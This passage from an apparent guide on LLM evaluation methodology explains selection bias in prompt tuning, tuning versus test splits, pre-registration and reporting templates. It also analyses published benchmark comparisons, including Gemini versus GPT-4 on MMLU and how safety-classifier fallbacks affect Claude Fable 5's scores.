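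Trying many contexts and reporting the highest score exaggerates what the model can do, because the winner is usually a context that was lucky as well as good. Suppose the tutoring company tries 20 contexts on the same 500 problems, and all 20 are in truth equally good. With the variances used earlier, the scores will still differ, with a standard deviation of 1.34 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then on average

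excess of the best score = m × 1.34 points

where m is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve.

| Contexts tried | m | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.0 |

The best of 20 contexts thus looks 2.5 points better than it is. If the company tries 20 contexts on model A and one on an equally able model B, A will lead by 2.5 points on average. Trying 20 contexts on each model would cancel the bias, provided the two models' scores are equally noisy.

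Rerunning the winning prompt on the same 500 problems removes only part of the excess. Two-thirds of the variance in this example comes from sampling noise, which a new run replaces. The other third comes from how well a context happens to suit these particular problems, which a new run doesn't change. The rerun score would still overestimate the score on new problems by about 0.8 points.

The bias is smaller when some contexts really are better than others. If their true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best observed score will be about 6.1 points above the average, of which about 5.1 points are real improvement and 1.0 is luck. Selecting the best context is therefore a sound way to find a good prompt, but the score used to select it is a poor estimate of how well it works. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked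 prompt frequently changes with the test conditions, especially when the evaluation budget is small.

### Separate questions for tuning and testing

The remedy is to choose the context with one set of questions and report the score on another. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three sets that share no questions:

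| Set | Purpose | Suggested size |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Trying things by hand and reading the outputs | 2 to 5 questions |
| Tuning | Comparing prompts and settings | 70–80% |
| Evaluation | The reported score, once tuning is over | 20–30% |

According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb. The number of questions in the exploratory and tuning sets is what matters, so evaluators don't need to use 70% of a very large benchmark for tuning.

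When a benchmark is small, using more problems to tune the prompt leaves too few for a precise evaluation. If a company uses 5 of its 500 problems for exploration, 375 for tuning and 120 for evaluation, the final score has no selection bias, but its standard error is 4.5 points, compared with 2.2 for all 500. With 95 problems for tuning and 400 for evaluation, the standard error would be 2.4 points. However, the tuning scores would be noisier, so the company would pick a slightly worse prompt on average. With 20 contexts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected improvement would fall from about 5.0 points to 3.9. A company that wants the best product might accept the first split, while one choosing between two models would probably prefer the second.

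The company can also use every problem for evaluation if it divides the problems into five parts, tunes the prompt on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. This takes five rounds of tuning and may produce five different prompts. The average score measures how well the model does after this kind of tuning, which is often what a buyer wants to know.

Even with separate sets, an evaluator can run several final tests and publish the most flattering one. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose *pre-registration*, a practice from medicine and psychology in which researchers record their plan before collecting results. They note that commercial developers have strong incentives to report only favourable benchmarks, comparisons or metrics. Their protocol lets evaluators change the plan if they document and justify the changes. For a test of how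 context affects scores, the plan should list the contexts, or the rule for generating them, and state when the search will stop.

### What to report

Mizrahi and colleagues note that the reports on several major models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, didn't disclose the instruction templates used to produce their scores. Developers may have good reasons for this, such as keeping test material out of future training data, but outsiders then can't tell which instructions the scores depend on. The following template, filled in with invented entries, covers the choices discussed so far.

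| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and service | Exact version, provider, reasoning effort, temperature |
| Full prompts | Ten text files, exactly as the model received them |
| Solved examples | GSM8K training questions; random seed 17; question numbers in order |
| Context files | None (for an agent, the full text and version of each file) |
| Harness | Name, version and any local changes to the code |
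| Token limits | 8,000 in, 2,000 out; 3 replies cut off |
| Answer extraction | Number after "ANSWER"; unreadable replies count as wrong; 4 unreadable |
| Contexts tried | 14 on the tuning set, 10 in the final test; reasons for dropping 4 |
| Score and spread | Average, lowest and highest over the ten contexts, with the margin of error |
| Results per question | One row for each question and context, with the output and the grade |

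The Network recommends keeping complete logs, including any grading model's, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. It also asks for the provider's name because companies that serve the same model may use different context lengths or compress the weights to save money.

Per-question results are the most useful item for checking a comparison. They let a reader regrade the outputs, find the questions where two models differ, and calculate a margin of error for the difference in scores. An evaluator who has to keep the questions secret can still publish the grades under coded question numbers.

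Suppose the company tests models A and B on the same 500 problems in the same ten contexts. A's lead in each context, in points, is

+4, +3, −1, +2, +5, 0, +3, −2, +4, +2

A's average lead across the ten contexts is 2.0 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the choice of contexts contributes a standard error of 2.3/√10 = 0.7 points. If A's lead on individual problems, averaged over the contexts, has a standard deviation of 25 points, the choice of problems contributes 25/√500 = 1.1 points. The combined standard error is √(0.7² + 1.1²) = 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +4.6 points. Because this interval includes zero, the company can report that A led in seven contexts, tied in one and trailed in two, but not yet that A is better at problems of this kind.

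An evaluator who used only one context would have missed this. They would have reported a 5-point lead for A with the fifth context, or a 2-point lead for B with the eighth.

Averages and best scores can also rank models differently, so a report should give both. Mizrahi and colleagues found that models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 with the best instruction for each, but fell behind on average because many wordings made them fail. They suggest the best score for developers who will build one application around a fixed prompt, and the average for measuring robustness. They also offer a combined score:

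combined = best × [1 − (best − average)]

A model with a best score of 0.90 and an average of 0.84 gets a combined score of 0.846, while one with a best score of 0.88 and an average of 0.86 gets 0.862. The second model ranks higher because its average is closer to its best score, but the weight the formula gives to that gap is arbitrary. Reporting the best and average scores separately lets readers choose their own weight.

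### Three published comparisons

**LLaMA and Falcon on MMLU, 2023.** Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard gave LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, 48.8% on MMLU, although Meta had reported 63.4%. Hugging Face investigated and published an explanation. Three programs in common use gave the models five solved examples but chose the model's answer in different ways:

| Program | Answer it counts | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
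|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | The most probable of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM | The most probable next token, whatever it is | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| lm-evaluation-harness, early 2023 version | The most probable full answer, letter and text | 48.8% | 52.7% |

Falcon-40B beats LLaMA-65B under only one of the three methods, so the results don't support a general conclusion that it is better. They do support the conclusion that LLaMA-65B can pick the right letter more often than Falcon. The third method still has some justification. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend a related one, which scores the text of the answers while showing the model all the options, because it reduces the bias towards particular letters. Scores from different rows aren't comparable.

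**Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU, 2023.** When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it set the model's 90.0% against 86.4% for GPT-4. The two figures came from different procedures. GPT-4's was OpenAI's own result with five solved examples. For Gemini, Google sampled 32 reasoned answers per question, took the majority answer if enough of them agreed, and otherwise used the model's single most probable response. Google's technical report includes the figures needed for a fairer comparison:

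| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |

With 14,042 questions, the sampling error is about 0.3 points, so both gaps are too large to be due to chance. The results support the claims that Gemini Ultra did better with Google's procedure and GPT-4 did better with five examples, but not that Gemini Ultra was better at MMLU in general. Even the two narrower claims are subject to some doubt about prompts that neither company disclosed. Google also announced that Gemini was the first model to outperform human experts on the test. Its lead over the experts' estimated score of 89.8% is 0.2 points, which is smaller than the sampling error, and it exists only with the 32-answer procedure.

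A newer problem with launch tables is that a tested product may contain more than one model. R&D World (2026) compiled the scores that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their mid-2026 models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Claude Fable 5 84.3% and GPT-5.5 83.4%. According to the notes, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights. When one of Fable 5's safety classifiers detects a risk, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over partway through the task, which accounts for the 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

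GPT-5.5's score is labeled "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own harness. Fable 5's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 therefore reflects differences in both model and harness, as well as the effect of the fallback. The table is enough to conclude that the two products performed about equally well, but not to rank them. Mythos 5's 4.6-point lead is better evidence of a more capable model, although the difference in harnesses could account for some of it.

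According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several outside organisations also could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score published under Fable 5's name would be weak evidence of Fable 5's own ability.

The launch table for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, includes AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The software company Vellum reports the results as 31.4% for Fable 5.1, 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 17.1% for Fable 5, and calls the rise from Fable 5 "nearly double". A footnote changes the meaning of that comparison, since Fable 5 scored zero wherever its safeguards intervened. If they intervened on a share s of the tasks, and those tasks were no harder than the rest, Fable 5's success rate without interventions would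 be

17.1% / (1 − s)

If the safeguards intervened on a fifth of the tasks, that comes to 21.4%, and Fable 5.1 would still be well ahead. The improvement would disappear only if they had intervened on 46% of the tasks. A customer can conclude that Fable 5.1 completes far more of these workflows than Fable 5 did, which is a valid in-use comparison. How much more capable the underlying model became depends on s, which anyone could calculate if Anthropic published the results for each task.
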